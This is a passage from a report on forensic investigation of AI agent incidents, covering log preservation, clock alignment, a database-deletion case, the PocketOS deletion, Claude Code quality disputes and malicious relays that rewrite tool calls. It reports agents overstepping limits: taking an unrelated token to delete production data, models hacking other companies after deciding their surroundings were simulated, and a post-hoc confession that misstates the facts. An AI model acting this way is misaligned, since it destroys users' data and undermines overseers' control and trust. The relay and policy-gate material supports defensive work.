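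Investigators should hash the copies, send the hashes to someone outside the company, and work on duplicates. Nobody should continue the original session to ask the agent what happened, because the agent can still run commands there and the agent program may replace a long session's history with a summary.

The company should write to the provider the same day, because the provider may delete its copy within 30 days. The letter should give the account, the request identifiers and the exact period with its time zone. It should ask the provider to keep the requests, completions and raw reasoning, the model version and settings, and any results from safety filters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers of agents keep complete logs for a default period, and longer when an incident needs further investigation. A provider may still refuse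 to release its logs, or even to keep them, without a court order, so the company should also download whatever records it can export itself.

Some incidents begin long before the damage. For example, an attacker might plant false statements in an agent's memory over several months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, a period that may end before anyone recognises such an attack. If the agent relied on stored notes or memory, investigators should preserve the older records as well.

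### Aligning the clocks

In the invented case, the database log records the deletion at 10:02:49, and the gateway log shows that the completion calling for it arrived at 10:04:20. If both timestamps are correct, the deletion happened 91 seconds before the model proposed it, which would clear the agent.

Investigators can test this with a harmless event that appears in both logs. Earlier in the session, the agent ran a command that listed the databases by size. The completion containing that command reached the gateway at 10:03:10, and the request containing the result passed through at 10:03:14. The database server must have answered the query between those times, but its log recorded the query at 10:01:37. The server's clock was therefore 93 to 97 seconds slow.

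Adding this correction puts the deletion between 10:04:22 and 10:04:26, just after the completion arrived. The shared event should be as close as possible to the incident. A second shared event after the incident is also useful, because a server may correct its clock between the two.

### Matching entries and building the timeline

Investigators match the gateway's entries with the provider's by `request-id`. If either record lacks that field, they may be able to use the completion's `id` or, failing that, a fingerprint of the content. Timestamps alone are unreliable when several subagents work at once. Fingerprints won't match if the provider's export has shortened the text, so investigators then have to compare the part that remains.

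Here the gateway log has five replies and the export has four. The developer interrupted one reply, and the export leaves out interrupted replies. The timeline below uses corrected times and stops when the website fails.

| Time | Event | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:40 | Developer: "The database server is nearly full. Free up some space." | Gateway, provider |
| 10:02:55 | The agent program sends the model the file `ops-notes.md`, which includes "customers_old is unused. Drop it if space runs low." | Gateway, provider |
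| 10:03:10 to 10:03:14 | A command lists the databases by size, with `customers_old` at the top | Gateway, provider, process log, database log |
| 10:03:31 | Developer interrupts a reply that has got as far as "The largest database is customers_old. The notes" | Gateway |
| 10:04:08 | Developer: "Just fix it." | Gateway, provider |
| 10:04:20 | A completion calls `run_command` with `dropdb customers_old` | Gateway, provider |
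| 10:04:21 to 10:04:26 | The laptop runs the command, and the server deletes the database | Process log, database log |
| 10:06:02 | The website fails to find a customer's account | Web server log |

The next step is to list every conflict, including those that turn out to be harmless:

| Conflict | What the investigators find |
|---|---|
| The database log puts the deletion before the tool call | The server's clock was slow |
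| The provider's export has one reply fewer | The developer interrupted that reply |
| The developer remembers asking only for the removal of temporary files | The recorded message has no such limit |
| Company policy requires a person to approve deletions, but nobody approved this one | The developer had set the agent program to approve every command |
| The notes describe the database as unused, but the website was using it | The file's history shows that the note was a year old, and the website had gone back to the database since |

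The conflict over approvals fits Pustozerova and colleagues' distinction between the autonomy a company intends an agent to have and the autonomy the agent has in practice. A report that quoted only the company's policy would misstate how much autonomy the agent actually had.

### Testing five explanations

The agent might have deleted the database because the user asked for it, because text in a file or web page misled it, or because the model called for the deletion unprompted. An intermediary might also have altered the provider's reply in transit, or the tool might have done something other than what the model called for. The table shows which evidence distinguishes each pair of explanations.

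| | Misleading text | Model's own choice | Altered reply | Tool fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | Recorded request: who wrote the instruction | Recorded request: whether the user gave one | Customer's and provider's copies of the completion | Completion against process and database logs |
| **Misleading text** | | Recorded request, then repeated tests with and without the text | Both copies of the completion | Completion against process and database logs |
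| **Model's own choice** | | | Both copies of the completion | Completion against process and database logs |
| **Altered reply** | | | | Both copies, then the process and database logs |

The reply contains `dropdb customers_old` in both the gateway's copy and the provider's export, so nobody changed the command between the provider and the gateway. Investigators should also compare the requests, since an intermediary could have inserted an instruction on the way to the model. They could not rule out either kind of change with only the gateway's copy.

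The process log contains the same command, and the database log records the deletion of the same database, which rules out a faulty tool at that step. But a tool can also cause harm earlier by giving the model a false result, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, where inserted code turned a failed test into a pass. Investigators should therefore check whether `customers_old` was the largest database.

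To decide whether the developer asked for the deletion, an investigator needs to know the exact words and what the developer could see. Neither of the developer's messages mentions a database or a deletion. The vague order "Just fix it" might look like approval in the provider's export, which omits the interrupted reply. The gateway's copy shows that the reply broke off before proposing anything. It also contains the system instructions given to the model, which the export leaves out and which include "Ask before deleting data."

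Two explanations remain, and the timeline alone cannot show which is correct. The model had read a note recommending the deletion and may have followed it, or it may have picked `customers_old` on its own because it had seen that this was the largest database.

The explanations can also combine. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent handles that context. In this case, the old note and the password that let the agent delete any database are both contextual factors. Treating a year-old note as current is a cognitive error, specifically a failure of understanding. Correcting the note would prevent this accident, but limiting the password's permissions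 would prevent many others.

### Replaying the request

Investigators may hope to settle the matter by sending the same request again and seeing whether the model proposes the same command. It often won't, even if the record is perfect, because a model normally chooses each token partly at random. Suppose the model would call for the deletion in 3% of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 20 replays is:

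1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

Investigators would need 99 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a few harmless replies are weak evidence about whether the original completion was genuine.

An exact reconstruction needs much more than the request. Ezell and colleagues list the model version, the runtime environment, the random seeds and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice of tokens varies. The customer may not know these or be able to set them, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. The systems the agent worked on have also changed, so if investigators restarted the session, the command that lists databases would no longer find `customers_old`.

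They can avoid that last problem by replaying only the request that led to the deletion, because it already contains the earlier messages and tool results. They should send it without an agent program attached, so that nothing executes the reply.

Replays are more useful for comparing rates. Investigators could send the request 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the model called for the deletion 41 times with the note and twice without it, the note was probably the main cause. If the counts were 41 and 39, the note made little difference. The result applies to the model that answers the replays, which may differ from the one that answered on the day of the incident.

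Removing the note can make the original reasoning blocks unusable with Anthropic's newest models. In that case, investigators should leave the blocks out of both sets of replays, so that the sets differ only in the note.

### Asking the model why

A model's later account of its motives is weak evidence because it is a new completion, generated from a conversation that now includes the damage and usually an accusing question. If the interface keeps no memory between requests, the model has no private record of its earlier decision except any reasoning that the agent program sends back. An investigator who asks "Why did you ignore the rule?" also assumes that the model noticed the rule.

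A model's reasoning from before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, which hindsight may have shaped. The earlier reasoning may mention a plan or a false assumption that investigators can check. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its action.

Investigators can test a confession by giving the model an invented history that includes a deletion it never proposed, then asking the same question. If the model produces an equally fluent explanation for that deletion, its account of the real one deserves little weight. A confession can still provide leads. For example, if the model writes that it never checked whether the database was in use, investigators can search the record for such a check.

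### The PocketOS deletion

An incident from April 2026 shows how much can remain unknown when nobody publishes the model traffic. PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single nine-second call. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

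Accounts differ even on the date of the deletion. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives 24 April. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day before the post, which fits 24 April.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't work. It looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then used the token to send Railway a `volumeDelete` command, which removed the storage volume that held the production data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

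Railway confirmed the command. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote for the company that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's interface treated it like any command from a person or an automated job. Railway's log alone therefore probably wouldn't show that an agent had sent it.

The two companies disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab listed kinds with narrower access and explained that this one covered the whole account, but conceded that Railway's process had not made the right choice obvious.

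They also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane at first believed the newest recoverable one was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept other backups offsite, and the old interface the agent used had only made the backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch.

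Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours so that the customer could change its mind, but the interface that the agent called deleted the volume immediately. An investigator who tested the dashboard would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about what the agent's command did. Railway has since added the delay to that interface too.

Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and The Deep Dive reports that neither made a public statement. Neither company appears to have published a log of the session.

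| Question | Published evidence | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a command delete the volume? | Crane published the command, and Railway confirmed it | Already settled |
| Did the model call for that command? | Crane's account | The completion with the tool call |
| Did anyone ask for the deletion? | Crane's account, and the agent's later statement that nobody did | The developer's messages and the system instructions |
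| Did a file or web page mislead the agent? | None | The requests before the deletion, with all tool results |
| Did an intermediary alter the reply? | None | Anthropic's copy of the completion, and the copy that reached the laptop |

Nothing in the published accounts suggests a misleading file or an altered reply, and Crane's version seems the most likely. But PocketOS may have had trouble making a full client-side record even if it had tried, because some versions of Cursor send their requests through Cursor's own servers. In that case, Cursor and Anthropic would have been in the best position to record the traffic.

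Crane's main evidence about the agent's motives is a statement the agent wrote afterwards, which Crane calls a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The record of its traffic might contain reasoning that supports this, but the statement alone cannot show that the model made this guess at the time.

The confession also doesn't fully match the facts. The agent quoted a rule against destructive `git` commands and wrote that it had broken its rules, but its command went to Railway and didn't involve `git`. It may have broken the spirit of that rule, or another rule in the project's instructions. Crane could describe the agent's instructions only as "consistent with" Cursor's documentation and the project's rules. A copy of the system instructions would show exactly what the agent had to obey.

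### What a mathematician's prompts revealed

Sometimes a customer suspects the provider of misusing data the customer sent. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes the dispute over credit that followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the closely related Euler equations using an uncommon method, adding a smooth outside force to the fluid. OpenAI's solution also used such a force, and Buckmaster had been putting drafts of the work into OpenAI's Codex.

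Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI's staff replied that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer about training.

OpenAI's public statements differ in scope. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" had influenced the system, including through training.

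The two months before that statement began in early July and include 15 August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained their result for the Euler equations. But Buckmaster had used Codex throughout the months of research, so the denial may not cover earlier drafts.

A client-side record could establish which ideas Buckmaster sent and when. Investigators could compare those dates with 28 August, when OpenAI began training the new model, and 1 September, when it started work on the problem. The record could also identify the account. Live Science notes that it was unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under a business agreement or as an individual, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on the drafts.

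If a complete record showed that the method never appeared in the prompts, it would rule out the prompts as the source. Finding the method in the prompts would prove that OpenAI received it, but not that anyone read it or that a model trained on it. The idea could also have reached OpenAI another way. The method came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted its effort.

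Comparing the proofs does not settle the question either. OpenAI points out that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas the pair's solution used one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI also offered to show the pair the prompts it had used. The prompts could show whether its staff had passed on the method directly, but investigators would need OpenAI's records to learn what was in the training data and who had access to user sessions. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

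### When the customer is the wrongdoer

A customer who uses a model to deceive others has no reason to keep an honest record or hand it over. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently without telling its local staff who was behind it. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), the Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under false bylines.

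The provider's logs were especially revealing because the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors about work that had happened elsewhere. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Such reports are also boasts, since the operators had reason to impress their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined the impact of the campaigns mentioned in those reports. It found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts.

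Outsiders can check part of this by reading the published articles and questioning the research centre's former staff. But they cannot check what the operators typed, how OpenAI linked the accounts, or why it traced them to Russia when the operators had hidden their location. OpenAI says it shared information with the authorities, who may be able to test its conclusions, but everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's account of what its logs contain.

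The same difficulty arises when a provider's own agents cause the harm. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, US lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of three incidents in which its models hacked other companies. A follow-up letter from the same office returned to their request for evidence beyond the model's transcripts. By Anthropic's account, one model correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself they were simulated. The lawmakers objected that Anthropic had described follow-up experiments without sharing the results.

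Publishing such logs in full could expose personal data or help other attackers. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the logs in public reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. For serious incidents, they suggest that investigators work with the model on the developer's premises, where they could run tests that are impossible with only a copy of the traffic.

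## Using old records to show that a service has changed

Some users complain that an agent seems to have become worse over several weeks, but they can't point to a single incident. Investigators can test that impression against old client-side records, which show how the agent behaved before anyone complained. The best-documented attempt concerns Claude Code in early 2026.

VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that on 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become too unreliable for complex engineering. Her complaint included an analysis of 6,852 saved session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Anthropic at first disputed her main conclusion, but on 23 April it confirmed that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse. However, those changes explain little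 of what the session files show.

### What the session files showed

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted the full analysis, which covers 30 January to 1 April. The sessions appear to be that developer's own.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
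| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break the surrounding code or duplicate something that already exists. In the later sessions, for example, Claude Code inserted new code between a comment and the function it described. But the analysis measured the agent's habits and did not count bugs or failed tests, so it doesn't show how much worse the code became.

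### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

The developer suspected that the model was reasoning less before it acted. This was hard to check because the reasoning text disappeared from the transcripts. It was missing from 1.5% of blocks on 5 March, 58.4% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. A proxy on the developer's side confirmed that the text no longer arrived in the streamed replies.

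Each block still had its `signature`, the encrypted copy of the reasoning. In 7,146 older blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The published figures imply about 0.378 characters of text for each character of signature, so a signature of 1,560 characters gives:

1,560 × 0.378 ≈ 590 characters of text

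By this method, the median block had about 2,200 characters of text up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March, and 600 after 12 March.

The size of the signature seems to follow the amount of reasoning. Green observed in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the encrypted data grows and shrinks with how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, as it stood in April 2026, the signature is identical whether or not the customer receives the reasoning text. Hiding the text should therefore not have affected the estimate.

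The signatures could have shrunk for other reasons. The visible text was only a summary of the reasoning, so the method estimates the summary's length. Anthropic also tells customers not to interpret the signature, and its format has produced different lengths before: signatures became much longer with Claude 4 models. If Anthropic had changed the format in mid-February, the signatures could have shrunk while the reasoning stayed the same. The developer could test this by calculating the ratio of text to signature separately for each week, but published only the overall correlation.

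Using the median length per block may be a bigger problem. In February, Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default for its new model, which lets the model decide when and how long to reason, including between tool calls. Suppose the model used to write one block of 2,000 characters before a task and now writes four blocks of 500 during it. The total is the same, but the median falls by three quarters. With adaptive thinking, the median can also hide a drop in reasoning, because a turn with no reasoning produces no block and so isn't counted.

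Token counts offer a separate check. Anthropic's output token count includes hidden reasoning, so an analyst can subtract the visible text and tool calls and treat the rest as reasoning. The published totals include everything the model wrote, so they allow only a crude comparison. Average output per request fell by about a fifth, from about 648 tokens in February to 525 in March.

### Anthropic's first reply

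Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered on GitHub and repeated the answer on Hacker News as bcherny. Claude Code had begun to send a header, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, that hid the reasoning. Cherny wrote that it did not reduce the reasoning. The header saved time because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries. Cherny suggested that Claude, which had drafted the analysis, might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning.

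The developer's own figures support Cherny on this point, since the estimate was about 560 characters just before the text began to disappear and 600 once it was gone. Cherny was less accurate in calling the change "UI-only", because the text never reached the customer's machine and so was missing from the customer's record as well as the screen.

Cherny named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a reply. Users could reverse both changes. The analyst replied that the problem persisted with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off.

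Hours later, Cherny looked at five sessions that another user had submitted. Anthropic's telemetry showed high effort on every request, but Cherny reported that the model had invented facts, such as the version of a payment service's interface, on turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to allocate too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported similarly poor results.

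Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this to reporters, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by its response.

### The April postmortem

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the agent program and its instructions. Anthropic wrote that the API was unaffected.

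By this account, the company lowered the default effort on 4 March because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Each request includes the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it took its previous steps. The program was supposed to drop the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

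The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems and that the models had not caused them. The postmortem supports the first conclusion but leaves some doubt about the second, because it doesn't mention the turns without reasoning, which Cherny had referred to the team responsible for the model.

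### Comparing the dates

The weekly figures for reads per edit show how poorly the postmortem fits the session files.

| Date | Event | Reads per edit that week |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 |
| Week of 16 February | No announced change | 2.8 |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls to medium | 2.5 |
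| 26 March | The bug begins to drop old reasoning | 2.0 |
| 1 April | The session data end | 1.6 |
| 16 April | Anthropic limits the length of replies | No data |

Most of the decline came before March, and the limit on replies was introduced two weeks after the data ends. The lower default should not have affected the developer's main sessions if they were already at maximum effort, although other users in the thread complained that they could not set the effort of subagents. The estimated length of the reasoning did not fall after 4 March.

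In the last week of data, from 24 March, the developer's interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, about twice the rate of the preceding two weeks. The bug of 26 March could have contributed to this rise. But Anthropic found that an unrelated display change had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so it may not have affected this developer.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms in Laurenzo's report align closely with the three causes. The symptoms sound alike, but the dates suggest that something else caused most of the decline in these files.

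The new model and adaptive thinking are the obvious candidates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes corrections dated 6 February, so the model came out during the period that the developer treated as the healthy baseline. That baseline may mix two models. Separating the sessions by the model name in each reply would show whether the agent's behaviour changed with the model. The developer had turned off adaptive thinking by April but did not give the date.

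### Other explanations for the figures

The developer's work also changed. In February, the developer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, this rose to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the 14-day baseline and 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March, or roughly 11 times as many per day. New projects may need less reading than old ones, and a person supervising ten sessions probably gives each one less guidance.

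Subagents could also distort the count. They made 26% of the requests in March, partly to do research for other agents. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis might count the edit as made without a prior read. It is unclear how the analysis treated such cases. But none of this easily explains the fall in mid-February, because the larger operation had not begun by then, according to the developer.

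Some of the measures depend on the complaint itself. The developer wrote a script that stopped Claude Code from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point". It triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before. The developer built it in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would give a fair comparison. The share of prompts that expressed frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, but this partly reflects the mood of someone who already believed the service was worse.

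Claude drafted the analysis, and the tables in it don't support some of its conclusions. One is that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times. The evidence given is that the median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after 7 March and only 2.6-fold before. But the wider range comes from two early-morning hours with just 13 and 50 blocks. Without them, the range is 988 to 2,616 characters, which is also 2.6-fold.

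The request counts look wrong too. The analysis lists 1,498 model requests for all of February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the 14-day baseline alone. More than ten tool calls per request seems unlikely, so the February records are probably incomplete. If so, the 80-fold rise in requests that the analysis reports for March is too high.

The developer considered January the best month and sent 7,373 prompts in it, but Claude Code had deleted most of that month's logs, leaving only 97 requests. The baseline therefore begins on 30 January. Its first three days have 21.8 reads per edit, more than three times the figure for the following week, so the ratio was far from stable even in the "good" period.

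### Tests that missed the faults

Despite these weaknesses, customers have reason to look into such questions themselves, because Anthropic's own checks did no better at first. The company began to investigate in early March and wrote that neither its internal use nor its tests initially reproduced the faults. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code. The bug of 26 March passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. It said that users who sent in specific examples had made the diagnosis possible.

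An independent test also missed the decline. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from a fixed set of programming problems. On 6 April, at the height of the complaints, the Hacker News commenter StanAngeloff noted that MarginLab's tracker was "reporting Nominal". In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 said the tracker had shown a significant drop of about 4% in January, the month the developer remembered as the best.

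The tracker's sample was too small to detect some of these faults. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be at least about 13.8% to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, or 2.3% with 1,400. The limit on replies lasted four days, during which the tracker ran 200 tasks. Quadrupling the sample from 50 to 200 halves the threshold to about 7%, so the tracker had little chance of detecting a 3% drop. A short task in a new session would also never trigger a bug that requires an hour's pause.

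### Keeping a record that can settle the question

A complete copy of the requests would have made much of this argument unnecessary, because changes to Claude Code's settings and instructions appear in the traffic it sends.

| Change | Where the client-side record would show it |
|---|---|
| Lower default effort | The effort value in each request |
| Hidden reasoning text | The `redact-thinking-2026-02-12` header |
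| Repeated loss of old reasoning | An instruction to clear reasoning, in every request after an hour's pause |
| Limit on the length of replies | A new sentence in the system instructions |

A recorder could compute a fingerprint of the system instructions and tool definitions each day and alert someone when it changes. Saved requests would also help check whether a provider has fixed a problem. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length limits were still in place after Anthropic had announced their removal, and a request saved that day would confirm or refute the claim.

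A change is easier to date when the logs record it directly than when it has to be estimated from the length of an encrypted field, as a dispute over caching shows. Providers store a recently processed history for a while so that the next request costs less. Another user examined nearly 120,000 calls and found that Claude Code had shortened this period from one hour to five minutes in early March. Anthropic confirmed the change and its date, 6 March, but argued that the longer setting was not always cheaper. In *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, recca0120 (2026) then found the same date in a separate set of logs, along with a further change from 9 April that affected subagents.

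Behaviour is harder to measure, so the customer should decide how to measure it before there is a complaint. It might choose reads per edit, interruptions per 1,000 tool calls and the share of changes that pass their tests, and write down exactly how to count each one, including the work of subagents. It can then send a hash of that document to an outside party, so that it can later prove it did not choose the measures to fit its complaint. It should also save several weeks of ordinary sessions outside the folder where Claude Code deletes old ones. Each session should be saved with the version of the agent program, the model name and the settings, so that an analyst can compare sessions run under the same conditions.

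Ordinary work changes from month to month, so the team also needs a fixed set of tasks that it can repeat from the same starting files. Some should be long, use subagents and include a pause of more than an hour. Comparing scores from different sets of tasks can mislead. In April, the testing project BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark, but VentureBeat reports that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

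To find the cause of a change, the team can run the tasks with both the current and baseline versions of the agent program. If only the current version does worse, the agent program is the likely cause. If both do worse, the cause is more likely to be the model or something else on the provider's servers. MarginLab's tracker always uses the latest release, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so it cannot make this distinction.

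An old version can still behave differently because Anthropic can switch experiments on and off remotely. Cherny explained in the caching dispute that turning off telemetry also disables these remote switches, which can shorten the cache period. The team should therefore compare the old version's requests with those in the baseline before it blames the model.

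## Detecting a substituted model or altered replies

If a relay has served a cheaper model or altered replies since the customer's first day, the customer cannot detect this by comparing new records with old ones, because they would look alike. The customer usually has to compare the relay's replies with replies from the provider's official endpoint instead.

### Why a log needs a reference

If a relay replaces one command with another, the customer receives only the replacement. The customer's recorder saves it exactly as it arrived, and the record passes every later check of its hashes and timestamps. Model substitution is just as hard to detect, because the relay also controls the reply's `model` field.

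A customer can detect an altered reply from the log alone only if the reply conflicts with something the customer already knows, such as a ban on tool calls in the request. Otherwise, the customer has to send the same requests to the official endpoint with the same settings and compare the replies. One pair of replies is rarely enough, because two official replies to the same request often differ. Tests therefore collect many replies from both the relay and the official endpoint, and check whether the two sets differ more than two sets of official replies would. If the major providers signed their responses, most of this statistical testing would be unnecessary.

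### Relays that altered tool calls

Liu and colleagues checked 28 paid relays from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free relays from public communities, for altered tool calls. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, they registered an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call to use an attacker's command or software.

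The researchers also let planted credentials pass through the relays. These were working keys whose only purpose was to show when someone else used them.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Altered them only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

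One malicious paid relay is too few to show whether paying makes a customer safer. The two relays that acted only under certain conditions would have passed a short test. One altered nothing in the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent program ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. Other relays may have had conditions that the researchers never met, so nine is the minimum number of malicious relays.

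The credential theft would not have shown up in any customer's log, because a relay can copy credentials without changing the traffic. The researchers learned of the theft only when someone used the stolen keys.

Even an honest relay can expose its customers if it buys access from a dishonest one. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators use. The key then served 100 million tokens of other people's traffic, including more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a relay operator or someone else had used the key.

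The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, at 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and real agents' traffic came to pass through them. They handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a dishonest operator could have run commands on those users' machines. The users had chosen only the first relay and could not see the rest.

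Attackers can also compromise a company's own gateway. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, widely used gateway software, in which malicious code gained access to every request and reply on affected systems.

### Three defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues then tested three defences that need no help from the provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved sites or install unapproved software. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A local log stores the request, the reply, the relay's address, connection details and a hash of the raw reply.

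| Defence | Altered commands caught | Altered software installs caught | Conditional alterations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Local log | None | None | None | None |

These figures come from samples that the researchers generated themselves. Real attackers may do better, and in a further test, an attacker who knew about the policy gate got past it every time. Anomaly screening would also be tiresome in daily use, since a 6.7% false-alarm rate means about 27 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 400 tool calls a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the screening caught only 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the altered installs.

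Once a relay turns out to be malicious, the company can search the local log for the sessions that were exposed to it and revoke the credentials that passed through them. The log did not prevent anything itself. Each entry took about 1.26 KB in the researchers' tests, but an agent's entries would be much larger in practice, since one Claude Code request can take 80 KB.

Crosley reports that the researchers sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, and that none checked whether the reply had changed. At least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a valid form. A request for the user's approval could still have stopped a command from running.

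### Twenty relays compared with the official service

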